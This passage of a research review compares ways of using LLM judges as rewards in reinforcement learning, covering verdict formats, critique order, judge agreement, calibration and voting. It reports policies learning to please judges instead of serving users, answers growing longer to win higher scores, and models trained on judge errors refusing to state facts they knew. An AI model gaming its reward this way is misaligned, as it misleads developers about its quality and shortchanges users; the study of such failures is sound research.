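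Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because if the two formats were equally good, ratings would do better in at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time. The result is clearer with GPT-OSS-20B, where ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons and added 0.011 on average.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and field, yet they usually trained better policies. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of the four combinations but trained the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

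Ties partly explain this. Suppose the stronger models score four answers 10, 8, 6 and 4 for how fully they meet a criterion, and agree that only the first meets it completely.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false verdict | true | false | false | false | 100% |
| Resulting advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | |
| Rating | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 87.5% |
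| Resulting advantage | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.39 | −1.43 | |

The true/false verdicts are all correct, but they penalise the second answer as much as the fourth. The ratings are all too low, but they still put the answers in the right order. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs throughout the experiments.

The example also shows why the accuracy figures for the two formats are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues checked true/false verdicts against a majority vote and ratings against an average score, counting a one-point difference as 90% agreement. Their stability figures are hard to compare for the same reason. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight combinations of policy, judge and field, but a judge that picks 4 or 6 at random gets 90% agreement on this measure, while one that picks true or false at random gets 50%.

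Safety training provides a more direct test of how much a finer verdict helps. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares two rewards from the same judge: its probability that an answer is safe, and a yes-or-no version of that probability. In its experiments, the probability reward reduced successful attacks on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, more than the yes-or-no version did. However, all 15 saved versions of the Llama policy trained with the probability reward lost to the original model on general questions, until the researchers added a separate reward for helpfulness.

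### Where the critique goes

Writing the verdict before the critique gave the best or joint-best policy score in 12 of 16 comparisons, and ties do not explain why. With the smaller judge, this order beat the usual critique-first order in all eight comparisons, even though it produced more tied pairs in all four combinations of policy and field. With GPT-OSS-20B, it came first in only four of eight comparisons, at most two ahead of either alternative. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that weak judges follow their own mistaken critiques.

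The format without a critique gave the most repeatable verdicts but came first in only 3 of the 16 comparisons. A developer who reran the judge and picked the format with the fewest changed verdicts would have chosen this one.

In one case, leaving out the critique also removed much of the training signal. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, the share of tied pairs rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of groups in which every answer received the same reward rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. The policy still did no worse, scoring 0.262 on HealthBench and 0.323 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 for the critique-first format. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run, but the results suggest that a policy can lose the signal from many groups without scoring noticeably worse.

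The researchers also tested how much verdicts changed when the judge was told to accept only what an answer states directly, or to accept reasonable implications as well. Verdicts changed least with verdict-first judging in seven of eight combinations. This kind of steadiness matches the policy results better than repeatability does, but a judge can also achieve it by ignoring the instruction.

### One call for the whole rubric

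Judging all 7 to 20 criteria of a rubric in one call saves most of the judge calls. But it made verdicts less accurate and less repeatable in seven of eight combinations, and raised the share of groups with no training signal in all eight. The resulting policy did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. This is the study's clearest case of steadiness, accuracy and policy quality moving in the same direction.

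Averaged over eight comparisons per judge, the single call lowered policy scores by 0.012 with Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.004 with GPT-OSS-20B. For the larger judge, that loss may be acceptable in order to eliminate at least six out of every seven calls.

The single call also made the smaller judge more lenient. Its share of "true" verdicts rose at every position in the rubric, but much more for criteria near the beginning and middle than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B showed much smaller shifts.

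Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, verdict-first judging beat critique-first judging in three of four, and the single call did better in two and worse in two. These results deserve less weight because they use each run's best validation score, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate more.

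### Similar judges, very different policies

Agreement with a stronger judge is a common test for a reward judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this agreement predicts the results of training. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard for good judging and used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used the judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

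The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows whether the policies trained with that judge received high scores from GPT-OSS-120B late in training.

| Judge | How it learned | Agreement | High scores late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Scores only | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | Scores only | 89.7 | No |
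| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Yes |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point in agreement with the standard but led to very different results. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the standard most often, yet the policies trained with it ended up scoring high with that judge and poorly with GPT-OSS-120B. Average agreement on a fixed set of answers is a poor predictor of how a judge will score the unusual answers that a policy may discover after hundreds of updates.

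Repeat noise cannot explain why only the reasoning judges produced policies that GPT-OSS-120B scored highly. All the scoring judges supplied an expected score computed from token probabilities, which has almost no repeat noise when the judge writes nothing first. The reasoning judges sampled their reasoning at temperature 0.7, so their scores could vary between calls. The two kinds of judge differ in much more than noise, but steadier rewards were clearly not enough to produce high-scoring policies.

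Liu, Yu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs and found that the policies had learned to please judges instead of serving the user. The same habits earned high scores from a different judge on a public benchmark. High scores from a stronger judge therefore don't always show that training worked. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research blog, also describes training in which the judge's scores keep rising while true quality declines.

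This warrants some caution about Zhang and colleagues' results, because their external grader was also GPT-OSS-120B. Their policies may have had less opportunity to exploit it, though, since the sharpest gains in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments came only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, and Zhang and colleagues report reward statistics for the first 80.

### A better reward with an uncertain benefit

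In mathematics, policies can be checked without a judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI used this to test their company's judge. They compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One used its ordinary token probabilities to give the probability that an answer was correct. The other had extra training to return probabilities for a set of options. Both averaged over the two orders of the options and adjusted their probabilities using the same labelled answers.

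They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps using rewards from each judge, random rewards, or rewards from the answer key. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the share of answers that were correct. The third column shows how often the judge ranked the correct answer first in groups where only one of eight answers was correct.

| Reward | Calibration error | Lone correct answer ranked first | MATH500 after training |
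|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 52.3% | 75.5% |
| Specially trained judge | 0.074 | 59.3% | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The specially trained judge supplied the better reward by both measures, but the policy trained on that reward scored only 1.3 points higher. The 95% confidence interval is −0.5 to 3.1 points, and it doesn't include variation between training runs because each reward was used in only one run. Testing one saved policy twice gave scores almost a point apart.

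There was also little room for improvement, because the policy trained with the ordinary judge was already within 1.4 points of the policy trained on the answer key. In 57% of training groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect judge of correctness would have given them all the same score. Judge quality might matter more on harder problems or on open-ended tasks where answers vary more in quality.

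Yue and Vance found a similarly small benefit from accurate judging when they trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They compared policies trained by knowledgeable graders with the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers to each question and refused the questions on which the samples agreed least. The policies and the untrained model refused equally often. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained model. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge could see the reference answer scored 1.0 point above it.

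They also trained policies without an outside judge, by rewarding the answer that most of the untrained model's samples agreed on. On new questions, these policies' average score was within 0.2 points of that of policies trained with the answer key. A reward can only favour answers that the policy already produces, so an accurate judge could teach it few new facts. Writing and planning may offer more room for improvement, because the policy can learn a general habit, such as checking a constraint, and use it on new questions.

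### Errors that more votes cannot fix

The same study shows that a perfectly repeatable judge can do serious damage. Its smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the software accepted answers above a fixed cut-off. One judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so the software rejected this correct answer at the strictest cut-off, about 0.98. Averaging repeated readings of the same probability would not have changed the decision.

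Different judges often rejected the same correct answers. Among four judges from different developers, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges therefore rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. Of the two models trained on these votes, one then refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the other refused to name 95%.

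Training amplified the judges' uncertainty. Under the strictest cut-off, Llama-3.1-8B refused 62% to 95% of the former states' capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

Averaging a good judge's ratings with a weaker judge's can also train a worse policy than using the good judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. Depending on the judge, the policy scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. It scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of those two judges' ratings.

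Ignoring answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. This could be a good use of a second judge's calls, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The table shows the results on a 1,000-question subset for different levels of allowed disagreement.

| Share of answers ignored | Score after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
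| 14% | 0.251 |

There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% of answers would hurt while ignoring 5% helped. Variation between training runs is a likely explanation, and the published confidence intervals for HealthBench do not include it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers trained five times with different random seeds. Their best method, which also gave more weight to confident judges, scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

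Some faults in a judge need a direct correction instead of more votes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues report answer lengths for policies trained with four judges, and with all four the policies learned to write much longer answers. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the average length on the 1,000-question subset rose from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. Adding a length penalty to the reward reduced it to 1,815 characters, while the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that rise may come from the test's length limit, which cut off many of the longer answers.

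### Testing only the swap or the number of samples

Most of these experiments change several properties of the reward at once. ArenaRL's large gains, for example, came with a judge that also received more of the policy's work. To measure the value of order averaging or repeated sampling, researchers need to train policies with rewards that differ only in whether they use that technique.

Ou and colleagues ran the only training study described so far that isolates the swap. When they removed just the swap from SERL, the resulting policy did worse. But in SERL the policy is its own judge and can amplify its own preference for one slot, so it is still unclear how much swapping improves a policy when the judge is fixed. Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison does not show this, because both of their judges averaged over the two orders.

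None of the studies varies only the number of samples from a fixed judge, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Yang, Chen and colleagues came closest with repeated tournaments, and found that more judging did not reliably help. Each tournament used new pairings, so the experiment changed the opponents as well as the number of verdicts.

Testing whether steadier judging trains better models takes a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 64 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, to train one policy for 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge. Detecting small effects also takes several runs. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ratings with true/false verdicts, the typical standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.006. At that level, an experiment needs about six runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01, and about 23 for a difference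 of 0.005.

A useful experiment would train policies with one judge call per pair, with two calls in the same order, and with one call in each order. Comparing the first two conditions would show the value of a second sample, and comparing the last two would show the value of swapping the order. The final test should use human graders or checkable answers, so that a policy cannot appear better only because it has learned to score well with LLM judges.
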